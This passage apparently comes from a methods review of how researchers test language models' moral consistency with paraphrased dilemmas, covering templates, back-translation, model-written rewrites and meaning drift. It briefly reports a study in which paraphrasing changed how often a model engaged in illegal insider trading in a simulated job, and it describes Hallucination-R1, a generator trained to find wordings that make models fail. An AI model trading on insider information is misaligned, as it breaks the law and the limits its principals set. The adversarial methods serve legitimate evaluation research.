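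*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) deals with this by limiting which answers it compares. It combines a fixed scenario with question wordings that each reflect a school of moral thought, three per school, and measures consistency only among the three wordings for the same school. Disagreement between schools is expected and does not count against the model. The comparison still relies on the three wordings expressing their school equally well, which someone has to judge by reading them.

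### Templates that generate the story

A template can also produce the story. For example, Kazuhiro Takemoto wrote a program that generates dilemmas for language models based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The program fills in who is in the car, who is on the crossing, how many there are, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car swerves. The surrounding sentences barely change, so two stories differ mainly in their facts. Comparing them helps show which facts affect a model's choice.

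To test the effect of wording, Oh and Demberg kept the generated stories and changed what surrounded them. They combined eight prompts with two styles of label, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)", to make 16 versions of each dilemma. The most consistent of the four models they tested this way was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. These are some of its results:

| Change to the original prompt | Answers that changed |
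|---|---|
| Different punctuation between instructions and cases | 11% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes a question | 11% |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 14% |
| The two stories swap places | 19% |
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 20% |
| The labels swap places, so that "Case 2" comes first | 37% |
| Both label changes together | 52% |

Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.61% of cases, and the other three models did so in under 2%. But the models' answers could vary at random, and none of the 16 prompts is an exact repeat of the original, so there is no direct measure of this variation among them. The 11% of answers that changed with the punctuation might be mostly chance. If chance alone made any two answers differ 11% of the time, and every dilemma were equally noisy, all 16 answers would match in about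 38% of cases. Chance could explain much of the shortfall from 100%, but probably not the whole drop to 12.61%, and it can't explain the effect of swapping labels.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program did not distribute the characters evenly between the two cases. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in about 75% of the dilemmas where the number of lives differed, and spared the pets in about 75% of those that set humans against pets. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore appear to favor larger groups, and pets over people, even if it ignored the story. After Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, two versions of the OLMo model showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions. One of the two picked Case 2 in 99% of the dilemmas.

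The main risk of templates is that one fault can affect the whole set. A careless sentence in a hand-written vignette spoils only that item, but the imbalance in Takemoto's program affected all 50,000 dilemmas in a run, and collecting more of them would not have reduced the bias. But a researcher who finds such a fault can repair every item by changing a few lines of code.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, used a similar generator to test 19 models in 107 languages. They checked the effect of wording on a smaller scale, with two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of the opening sentence, which introduces the car and its failed brakes, but did not paraphrase the rest. The program put the same five openings in front of all the dilemmas, which makes the method closer to a template with five openings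 than to five paraphrases of each story.

In 75.9% of samples, at least four of the five paraphrases produced the same answer. With two possible answers, at least three of the five always agree, so four is the lowest threshold that means anything, and coin tosses would reach it 37.5% of the time. Any two paraphrases agreed 81% of the time on average. Jin and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would make 57% of pairs agree, for example, then observed agreement of 81% gives

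(0.81 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.56

There are only five paraphrases, so it is easy to check them for drift, and one has changed the meaning. In the original opening, the car is about to cause one of the two sides to die. Three paraphrases keep the death and another uses the word "fatalities", but in the fifth the brake failure is "putting either of the two sides at risk". A risk of harm is less serious than a certain death, and a model could reasonably weigh it differently.

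The softer sentence affects the two statistics differently. Suppose the other four paraphrases always produced the same answer and the softer one always produced the opposite. The share of samples in which at least four of five paraphrases agree would still be 100%, but agreement between pairs would fall to 60%, because four of the ten pairs include the softer sentence. Reporting each paraphrase's agreement with the rest would show whether the softened wording lowered the scores.

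### Four wordings of the trolley problem

Researchers can also write each variant by hand to test a particular suspicion about a prompt. Himmelreich (2026) did this in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* to check a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. That study reported that o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without that step. A utilitarian answer here saves the greater number, either by pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one (the trolley problem) or by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley (the footbridge version).

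Himmelreich compared an original prompt with three variants. The original began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no. One variant reversed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", another described the scenario instead of naming it, and a third, called neutral, asked "Is it morally permissible" instead of "Should I". Four OpenAI models answered each prompt 100 times. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. The reasoning models are o3 and o3-mini.

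| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

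The claim about the trolley problem did not hold. With the described and neutral prompts, all four models said "yes" at least 94% of the time, whether or not they reasoned first. The claim about the footbridge partly held, since the reasoning models said "yes" more often than GPT-4o with every prompt. But the reasoning models also refused often, and with the original prompt, o3-mini gave no answer 86% of the time.

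Refusals also explain most of GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 100%. With the original trolley prompt, it said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise refused or gave no clear answer. The new wordings mostly got it to answer, so it would be a mistake to record the rise as a change of moral view. Himmelreich reasonably recommends analysing refusals instead of discarding them.

Himmelreich calls the variants semantically equivalent, but the neutral one asks what is permissible rather than what the user should do. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o-mini usually called pushing permissible but almost never answered that the user should push. Those answers could form a coherent moral position, but they may not reflect one, because on the trolley problem the model answered "yes" even to a prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The described variant keeps "Should I" and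 is the better test, although it spells out facts that the original leaves the model to recall.

The study also found by accident that GPT-4o's answers changed over nine days. It said "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time on 14 March, with the same text, settings and model version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model. A researcher who tested the original wording one week and a paraphrase the next could mistake such a change for an effect of wording. Running all the wordings in the same session, in mixed order, avoids this.

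### Asking people to retell the problem

Himmelreich's variants are short, and each changes one thing. For a wider range of wording, someone has to rewrite the text, as Libert and colleagues did for their simulated jobs. The most carefully documented large-scale example of human rewriting comes from outside moral judgment. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems that have right answers. In most of the problems, a model has to say whether new information makes a claim more or less likely. A quarter of the 1,000 problems concern social conduct.

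Paid online workers saw each problem in context and rewrote the key sentence or sentences. To encourage variety, the screen showed them as they typed how many words their version shared with the original. Three workers produced three paraphrases each. One researcher then read every paraphrase in context and rejected any that changed the answer, contradicted the context or no longer fitted the situation. Another researcher and two outsiders checked a sample of 100, and the four readers agreed closely on which to accept (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

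One problem pairs the claim that it is okay to cancel a job interview with the new information "You are too lazy to get out of bed." The researchers accepted the paraphrase "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" and rejected "You're feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed." In the rejected version, the person still stays in bed and misses the interview, but the reason changes from laziness, a poor excuse, to illness, a good one.

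Assuming every worker supplied all three paraphrases, the researchers rejected about 14% of them. The rate was about 7% for problems that ask for the best explanation of a short story and 18% for those about social conduct. Small changes may do more damage when the subject is how people should behave. The social problems also gave workers less context, which could help explain the difference.

To measure consistency, Srikanth and colleagues ask how likely a model is to be right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

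*P*_C = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] over all problems

Two models that are each right 80% of the time can have very different values of *P*_C. A model that gets every paraphrase right on 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest has a *P*_C of 1, because its errors depend only on the problem. A model that gets four out of five paraphrases right on every problem has a *P*_C of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because its errors depend on the wording.

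The measure also works for moral dilemmas. When only two verdicts are possible, being right on both wordings or wrong on both means giving the same verdict twice, so θ can be the share of "yes" verdicts instead. With small paraphrase sets, the result is slightly too high because the formula allows for drawing the same paraphrase twice. For example, four "yes" verdicts and one "no" give 0.68, but only six of the ten pairs of different paraphrases agree.

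Srikanth and colleagues also had two programs paraphrase the same problems, and a researcher checked those paraphrases too. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. RoBERTa, an older language model, was less consistent on the human paraphrases than on the automatic ones in three of the four sets of problems. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that testing only with automatic paraphrases can mislead, since models may handle the simple changes that programs tend to make well.

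Part of that gap may come from the paraphrases themselves. The human versions were also further from the originals in meaning, according to an automatic measure, and the researchers deliberately allowed small additions. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" for "The man got a discount". This is harmless when the question is whether the man is smiling. In a moral dilemma, a similar addition could decide the answer. "Tom took two tablets" and "Tom pocketed two tablets for later" might both fit the same situation, but only the second casts doubt on whether he has a bad back.

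## How are paraphrases made by back-translation and language models?

Few researchers can pay people to rewrite thousands of dilemmas, so most large paraphrase sets come from programs. The older automatic method is *back-translation*, in which a program translates a text into another language, called the pivot, and then translates the result back. It has five steps:

1. Choose a pivot language, such as Czech.
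2. Translate the text into the pivot, keeping the translation system's best few versions.
3. Translate each of those back, again keeping the best few.
4. Delete near-copies of the original and of one another.
5. Check whether the rest keep the meaning.

Keeping five translations in each direction gives up to 25 candidate paraphrases. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021), which calls the method round-trip translation, says that filtering is important because translating twice can introduce errors.

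The best-known collection made this way, *ParaNMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2017), skipped the outward translation because it started from sentences that already existed in both Czech and English, many of them film subtitles. Wieting and Gimpel used a program to translate the Czech into English and paired each translation with the existing English sentence. This took over 10,000 hours on graphics processors and produced more than 50 million pairs. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017), searched among 50 candidate translations at a time and treated each result as a possible paraphrase.

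Wieting and Gimpel wanted training data for programs that compare sentences, and such data can include some bad pairs. Two experts rated 100 pairs from each of five bands of an automatic similarity score. In the top band, 86 pairs had the same meaning apart from unimportant details, 13 were only roughly equivalent, and one was not equivalent. With the bands weighted by size, about 56% of all pairs had the same meaning. In the bottom band, 92 of the 100 pairs did not match, yet 94 of the translations were free of grammatical errors, so correct grammar does not show that a paraphrase is good. Many of the worst pairs came from mismatched sentences in the original Czech–English collection. Translating each sentence into another language and back avoids this problem.

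Even a paraphrase that looks reasonable can lose a detail needed for a moral judgment. One published example pairs "i've taken out tons and tons of guys" with "i've done it to dozens of men". If the speaker is a hired killer, someone who read only the second sentence couldn't tell.

### What a pivot language can lose

Earlier work had found little difference between Czech, German and French as source languages for training data, and Wieting and Gimpel did not choose Czech for its grammar. The pivot matters more for a single vignette, because languages differ in what their grammar requires a speaker to express. When the pivot leaves something out, the return translation has to fill it in by guesswork.

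| What gets lost | Pivot | Original | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Finnish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she" | "he will probably lose his job" | "she will probably lose her job" |
| Tense | Mandarin, whose verbs have no tense | "his back hurts" | "his back hurt" |
| Definiteness | Czech, which has no articles | "two painkiller tablets" | "the two painkiller tablets" |
| Politeness | English, for a vignette written in German | Tom addresses Maya with the formal "Sie" | Tom addresses Maya with the familiar "du" |

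Some of these changes are slight. "The two painkiller tablets" suggests that the ward had only two, or that a nurse had set them aside for a patient. The familiar "du" makes Tom and Maya sound closer.

The Finnish case is worse. The vignette about the night nurse contains the sentence "If she reports him, he will probably lose his job." In Finnish, "she", "him" and "he" can all become forms of the same pronoun, *hän*, so the sentence no longer makes clear who would lose the job. A program could plausibly translate it back as "If she reports him, she will probably lose her job." Maya would then be risking her own job, and a model that had told her to report Tom might reasonably change its advice. A careful human translator would repeat Tom's name, but a program that translates one sentence at a time is more likely to make the mistake. Replacing the pronouns with names before translating would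 prevent it.

No published study appears to have used back-translation to paraphrase moral vignettes, but several have used it to check translations. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) translated dilemmas into six languages, translated them back into English and compared the meanings by hand. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) added a check by native speakers of five languages, who suggested changing one or two words per dilemma. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) also relies on back-translation, while *Geometry of Values* (2026) applies it only to a small sample.

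This check can miss the errors that matter here. If the program happens to pick the correct reading, in which Tom would lose his job, the English looks right and nobody notices that the Finnish is ambiguous. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) warns that a translation can be literally accurate and still lose hints and moral overtones. It therefore adds a second benchmark, UniMoral, which it describes as collected separately in each language. But *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, which introduced UniMoral, reports that those scenarios were translated too.

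### Asking a language model for rewrites

Most recent studies simply ask a language model for paraphrases. The researcher writes an instruction, such as this invented one for the vignette about Maya:

> Rewrite this vignette in different words. Keep every fact on the list below and add none. Do not use words that praise or blame anyone. Leave the final question exactly as it is.

The researcher can also include a few finished paraphrases as examples. Models imitate examples closely, so an example that changes "sees" to "catches" may do more harm than a vague instruction.

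Next comes the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities. If word *k* has score *l*ₖ, then

Pr(word *k*) = exp(*l*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*)

Suppose that after "Maya sees Tom" the only possible next words are "take" and "steal", and that "steal" has a 10% probability at temperature 1. That probability falls to about 4% at temperature 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.4, and rises to 25% at 2. A higher temperature therefore gives more varied paraphrases but also more unwanted words, and a vignette has many places where one could appear.

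Finally, the researcher decides how many candidates to request and which to keep. Keeping the most similar ones leaves near-copies that barely test the model, while keeping the most varied ones favours those that have changed the meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured this trade-off by having several models rewrite factual questions, with DeepSeek-V3 judging whether the meaning had survived:

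| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Same meaning, according to the judge | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

Qwen3-8B's paraphrases mostly stayed close to the original wording, but the small Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording and often changed the question. The two larger models did well on both measures, although DeepSeek-V3 was scoring its own paraphrases.

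### SaGE's 10,000 moral questions

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) used a language model to build an early large set of paraphrases of moral questions. They drew 10,000 questions at random from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of 38,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. These are single questions, such as "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?", whereas most paraphrase studies of dilemmas use short stories.

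Bonagiri and colleagues used Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, to write five paraphrases of each item. They chose it after a "qualitative visual inspection" of its output. In the prompt, they gave the model one example and told it to be concise and not to change the meaning. They then kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that rewards similar meaning and different wording.

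Eleven models answered the questions. For each answer, Vicuna also wrote a "rule of thumb", a short statement of the moral principle behind it. A higher SaGE score means that the answers to a question, or the rules behind them, are more alike, as measured with embeddings. No model scored above 0.681, and Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent.

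Bonagiri and colleagues had human annotators look at 500 items and judge whether pairs of answers meant the same thing, but the annotators did not check the paraphrases. They agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.868, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their judgments correlated moderately with the SaGE score, at 0.56 for answers and 0.59 for rules. This is evidence that the score measures similarity between answers, but not that the questions were equivalent. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that no one fully monitored the paraphrases.

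That matters because it is easy to change the meaning of a short question by accident. "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" suggests that it sometimes is. An invented paraphrase, "Is it worth fighting a battle you will lose?", removes that suggestion. A model could answer the first with an example of a worthwhile lost cause and the second with "usually not" without contradicting itself.

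*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the same project, does score the paraphrases, though only automatically. The paraphrases scored 0.860 on a version of the same measure, well above the 0.681 for the best model's answers. Bonagiri and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models are inconsistent. But answers can vary more than paraphrases, because a model can defend the same view with different reasons each time. It would be fairer to compare a model's answers to five paraphrases with its answers to one question asked five times.

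Bonagiri and colleagues compared repeated questions with paraphrased ones, using 500 questions at several temperatures. When the model received the same question five times, its answers became less alike as the temperature rose, but temperature made almost no difference when it received five paraphrases. They conclude that the inconsistency is intrinsic to the model. The result suggests that something other than chance caused the inconsistency, but paraphrases that differed slightly in meaning would have produced the same pattern.

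### How Moore and colleagues checked their paraphrases

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put more effort into checking. They had GPT-4 write questions on over 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, then paraphrase and translate them, which gave more than 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The prompt told GPT-4 to ask the same thing without biasing the result, and to ensure that anyone who would answer "yes" to the original would also answer "yes" to the paraphrase. The last condition helps because a paraphraser can easily reverse a question by accident.

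The researchers read all the English paraphrases. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had changed, and none of the 396 on uncontroversial topics. In one rejected pair, the original question was whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the paraphrased question was whether doing so was its "responsibility". Someone can favour the policy without thinking that the government owes it to anyone.

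For the other languages, Moore and colleagues showed bilingual annotators all the paraphrases of a question and asked whether they were "asking the same thing". The annotators said yes for 389 of 562 sets (69%). The researchers report that this is significantly better than chance (50%), but chance is a very low standard for a paraphrase set.

The researchers rejected about 0.3% of the English wordings, while the annotators rejected 31% of the sets in other languages. The rates differ partly because one bad paraphrase was enough to reject a whole set. If each of the five wordings in a set was equally and independently likely to be bad, a 31% rejection rate for sets would correspond to about 7% for individual wordings, which is still far above 0.3%. GPT-4 may have been worse at paraphrasing in other languages, the annotators may have been stricter or more careless, or the researchers may have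 been too generous to their own material.

Some of the English paraphrases they kept support the last possibility. Censorship was among the topics on which models were least consistent. One version of a question asks whether governments may "resort to censorship" to protect national security, and another asks whether they should be allowed to "employ" it. "Resort to" makes censorship sound like a regrettable last step. A third asks whether national security is an appropriate "justification for censorship", which is closer to asking how good an argument is. These differences are small, but they show that models can look inconsistent on a topic partly because its paraphrases differ slightly in meaning.

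Overall, Moore and colleagues found that large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, at least as consistent as 81 human participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people could answer only "yes" or "no", so any change of answer counted in full, while the researchers could measure small shifts in a model's probabilities.

### One change at a time

A researcher can reduce drift by giving the paraphraser less freedom. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit Reddit dilemmas at a temperature of 0.4, with one kind of change per prompt. One prompt allowed it to remove a single sentence, another to change one trivial detail, and another to insert one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens (about 15 words). A reader can quickly compare each result with the original, and if the verdict flips, there is only one intended change to consider as the cause.

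When a full rewrite changes every sentence, the results don't show which words mattered. Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing one scenario changed how often a model engaged in illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points, but a figure like that can't be traced to particular words if the whole text is different. Small edits avoid this problem, but they test only a little of the variety in how people write, and they can still change the meaning. For example, removing one sentence from the vignette about Maya could delete both Tom's bad back and his request for silence.

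Another control is to forbid a risky construction. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 exam questions, "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". The ban makes sense because a lost or misplaced "not" can reverse a question, but it is harder to apply to a story that already contains a negation. Tom "asks her not to tell anyone" would have to become something like "asks her to keep it secret", which sounds a little more furtive.

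Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models and found that, on average, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but most of them scored lower on the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues' main argument that the paraphrases kept the meaning is weak. They point out that the number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases. But that number can never fall, because adding a wording can't remove an earlier answer, so paraphrases that changed the meaning of every question would also have passed this test.

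Lunardi and colleagues also found that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This is mildly reassuring about whether later paraphrases get worse, but all five could still be equally flawed. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan to check them by hand.

### Training a generator to make models fail

Instead of collecting ordinary paraphrases, a researcher can look for the wordings that cause the most trouble. Yu and colleagues trained a model to do this for factual questions. Their generator, Hallucination-R1, starts from Qwen2.5-3B and learns in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward for paraphrases that keep the meaning and differ from one another. In the second, it also has to make another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answer incorrectly a question that it got right in the original wording. The reward for each paraphrase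 in the second stage is

- 0 if DeepSeek-V3 judges that the meaning has changed, or if the model still answers correctly
- 1 + diversity + error otherwise

Diversity ranges from 0 to 1, and error is 1 for an answer that partly matches the correct one and 2 for an answer that is plainly wrong. A faithful, natural paraphrase that the model answers correctly therefore scores zero. The prompt's suggestions for making a question harder without changing its meaning include passives, double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

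The method works, at least by its own measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a single paraphrase made Qwen2.5-7B give a wrong answer to 45.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 30.3% when the paraphrases came from the untrained Qwen2.5-3B. But DeepSeek-V3, given the same prompt and no special training, reached 50.8%, so the training may be unnecessary for a capable model.

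No comparable generator seems to exist for moral dilemmas, and building one would be risky. A search for wordings that change a model's answer also finds wordings that change the question, because changing the question is one of the easiest ways to change the answer. If *d* is the share of paraphrases that contain drift, *f*_drift is how often those flip the verdict, and *f*_faithful is how often the others do, then the share of flips that come from drifted paraphrases is

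*d* × *f*_drift / [*d* × *f*_drift + (1 − *d*) × *f*_faithful]

Suppose that 5% of paraphrases contain drift, that these flip the verdict 60% of the time, and that faithful ones flip it 5% of the time. If a researcher keeps only the paraphrases that flip the verdict, 39% of that set will contain drift.

Researchers who attack text classifiers encountered this problem years ago. A text classifier labels a text, for example as a positive or negative review, and an attack rewrites the text so that the classifier gets the label wrong. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reported that all the attack methods it tested tended to change the sentiment of the text, so the classifier's new label could be correct. *TCAB* (2022) had five people rate each of 5,581 attacked texts and found that the original label still applied in only 61% to 74% of cases, depending on the method. Some of the other cases reflect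 ordinary disagreement, since people would not agree with every label on unaltered texts either.

Yu and colleagues' judge is supposed to prevent this, but a generator under pressure to cause failures will also learn which errors the judge misses. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.5% of the single paraphrases. Human annotators accepted 83% of a sample of 100, a figure that could be off by about seven points either way. If the 83% is accurate, at least 4.5% of all the single paraphrases passed the judge but would have failed with human annotators.

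Drift on this scale hardly matters for a weak model. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 55% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, far more than drift could explain. But GPT-5 failed on only 6.2%, and drift could account for 4.5 of those points if every wrongly accepted paraphrase led to a wrong answer. Testing a more consistent model therefore requires cleaner paraphrases.

Searching for failures is still a good way to find possible weaknesses, provided that someone rereads each failure before counting it. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting a "real" success rate that counts only cases where people confirm that the meaning was preserved. A study of moral dilemmas could do the same. It should also report flip rates from an ordinary sample of paraphrases to show how often flips typically occur.

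### Why the model under test should not write the paraphrases

In Lunardi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the 34 models tested. It was among the most consistent. This may reflect real consistency, since it was also the fifth most accurate model and the other accurate models were consistent too. But it may have had an advantage because it was tested on its own phrasing, to which a model assigns high probability. The study's design can't separate these two explanations.

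Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided the problem by not testing Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cite evidence of self-preference bias, the tendency of models to favour their own text, perhaps because of its style.

Another danger arises when a model is tested on paraphrases it wrote. If the model treats "takes" and "steals" as interchangeable, it will swap one for the other when it paraphrases and give the same verdict on both, so its consistency score stays high. A model that correctly distinguishes the two words will score lower, because it changes its verdict when the paraphrase adds an accusation of theft.

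A generator trained to cause failures can introduce the opposite bias. Hallucination-R1 was trained using Qwen2.5-3B's mistakes on the SimpleQuestions dataset. On new questions from that dataset, at least one of five paraphrases caused an error for 87% of those that Qwen2.5-3B had originally answered correctly. For four other small or medium-sized models, the figure was between 71% and 76%. Qwen2.5-3B did not stand out in this way on the other two datasets, so a ranking based on SimpleQuestions alone would have been unfair to it.

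Paraphrasing with a different model from the one being tested may not be enough, because the two may be related. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write their paraphrases and then tested GPT-4o, from the same company. Bonagiri and colleagues used a version of Vicuna derived from Llama 2 to write theirs, and tested two Llama 2 models, though not Vicuna itself. The larger Llama 2 model scored 0.595 for consistency, the highest of the open models, but the smaller scored only 0.362, so being related to the paraphraser did not reliably improve consistency.

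The safest approach is to have two or more unrelated models paraphrase the same vignettes and to report the tested model's flip rate separately for each paraphrasing model. If the rate is much higher on one model's paraphrases than on another's, the researcher should reread those paraphrases before drawing any conclusion about the tested model.

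## What do paraphrasers change without being asked?

The hurried rewrite of Maya's dilemma, which begins "Maya catches Tom stealing drugs from the ward", is fluent and never contradicts the original. But it is a third shorter (28 words instead of 42), and nearly every phrase is different. Most of the differences are drift in the stakes, in agency (who does what to whom), in the intent that the wording implies, or in the emotional tone.

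| Original | Rewrite | Kind of drift | Likely push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sees" | "catches" | tone, intent | towards reporting |
| "take" | "stealing" | intent | towards reporting |
| "two painkiller tablets" | "drugs" | stakes | towards reporting |
| "says his back hurts" | left out | intent | towards reporting |
| "asks her not to tell anyone" | "begs her to keep quiet" | tone | either way: he sounds desperate, but also guilty |
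| "will probably lose his job" | "will lose his job" | stakes | against reporting |
| "report him" | "turn him in" | agency, tone | against reporting, if anything |

The effects in the last column are guesses, but they clearly don't all push the verdict in the same direction. "Stealing drugs" makes Tom look worse, while the certain loss of his job makes reporting him look harsher. If these effects cancelled out, the verdict would stay the same and the changes in meaning would go unnoticed.

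Two losses fit none of the four kinds. The rewrite no longer mentions that Maya is a nurse or that Tom is her colleague, and those roles are part of what makes the case hard. Some language models seem prone to dropping words about people. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) measured the share of "social" words, a category that covers people, relationships and conversation, before and after models rewrote texts by men and women. In the men's texts, full rephrasing lowered the share from 7.5% to 6.3% with Gemini and to 6.1% with GPT-3.5, while Llama 3 left it unchanged. GPT-3.5 lowered it to 6.0% even when asked only to correct syntax and grammar. These averages don't show which words disappeared, but they could include words like "colleague".

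The faulty rewrite is invented, and real ones are usually better. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of 100 edited dilemmas, six edits failed, which puts the true failure rate between about 3% and 12%, but many of the edits changed only one sentence. The best measurements of what models change when they rewrite a whole text come from essays, news and social media posts, and nobody seems to have repeated them on moral vignettes.

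### Bigger stakes and lost hedges

A paraphraser who needs a different word often picks a broader one. Replacing "painkiller tablets" with "drugs" is still accurate, but the reader no longer learns how many Tom took or how strong they were. Readers fill the gap with a typical case, and stealing drugs from a hospital probably makes them think of morphine rather than something for a sore back.

Paraphrasers drop hedges because the remaining sentence shows no sign that a word is missing. "He will lose his job" is as grammatical as "he will probably lose his job". If a reader takes "probably" to mean a 70% chance, removing it raises the expected harm of reporting by 43%.

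Models can remove hedges even when the instructions are strict. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021. The instructions ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the comparison and contradicted the conclusion.

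The models also received an expert's comments on each draft, and these could concern content as well as style. A comment on content might explain why the same edit added a phrase about production costs, but it hardly explains the reversal.

Changes like these produce a new case rather than a new description of the old one. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a review of framing experiments, excluded studies that changed the facts between versions, such as the number of workers on a trolley track.

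Some changes of fact, however, have surprisingly little effect on people's moral judgments. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked 740 people online about 15 vignettes, three of which differed only in luck: a pedestrian dies, a pedestrian escapes, or no pedestrian is there. One group, which saw the death first, rated how far they agreed that the conduct was "wrong" on a scale from 1 to 9, and their averages for the three cases were 7.71, 7.60 and 7.42. But they rated all three cases, so they may have wanted to look consistent.

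Replacing "two painkiller tablets" with "drugs" may well matter more than luck, because it changes what Tom did and not only how things turn out. Nobody seems to have measured how much this kind of replacement changes people's verdicts.

### "She toppled the candle" and "the candle toppled"

Grammar lets a writer describe the same event while saying more or less about who did it. "Tom took two tablets" names Tom as the agent. "Two tablets were taken" implies that somebody took them but doesn't say who, and "two tablets went missing" doesn't even imply that. Verbs also differ in how directly they link a person to an outcome. A driver who "killed" a cyclist seems closer to the death than one who "was involved in a fatal collision".

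The faulty rewrite doesn't change Tom's role, since he is the subject of "stealing" as he was of "take". Maya's role changes slightly, because to "report him" is to pass on information so that someone else can decide, while to "turn him in" is to hand him over. Neither text names who would dismiss Tom. A paraphraser who wrote "she will probably cost him his job" would make Maya responsible for the hospital's decision.

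One of the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' collection mentions the death of a woman "at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5 mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber", so the car is no longer described as killing anyone. This is one example, and there seems to be no count of how often models shift agency when they paraphrase. The problem could be common in paraphrase sets built to make models fail, because the prompt for Hallucination-R1, which generates such paraphrases, recommends using the passive voice.

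The best-known experiments on agency and blame are in *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010). In the first, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the version that 116 of them read, she was the agent: she "flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", "toppled the candle" and "overturned the table". The other 120 read that "her napkin flopped", "the candle toppled" and "the table overturned". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

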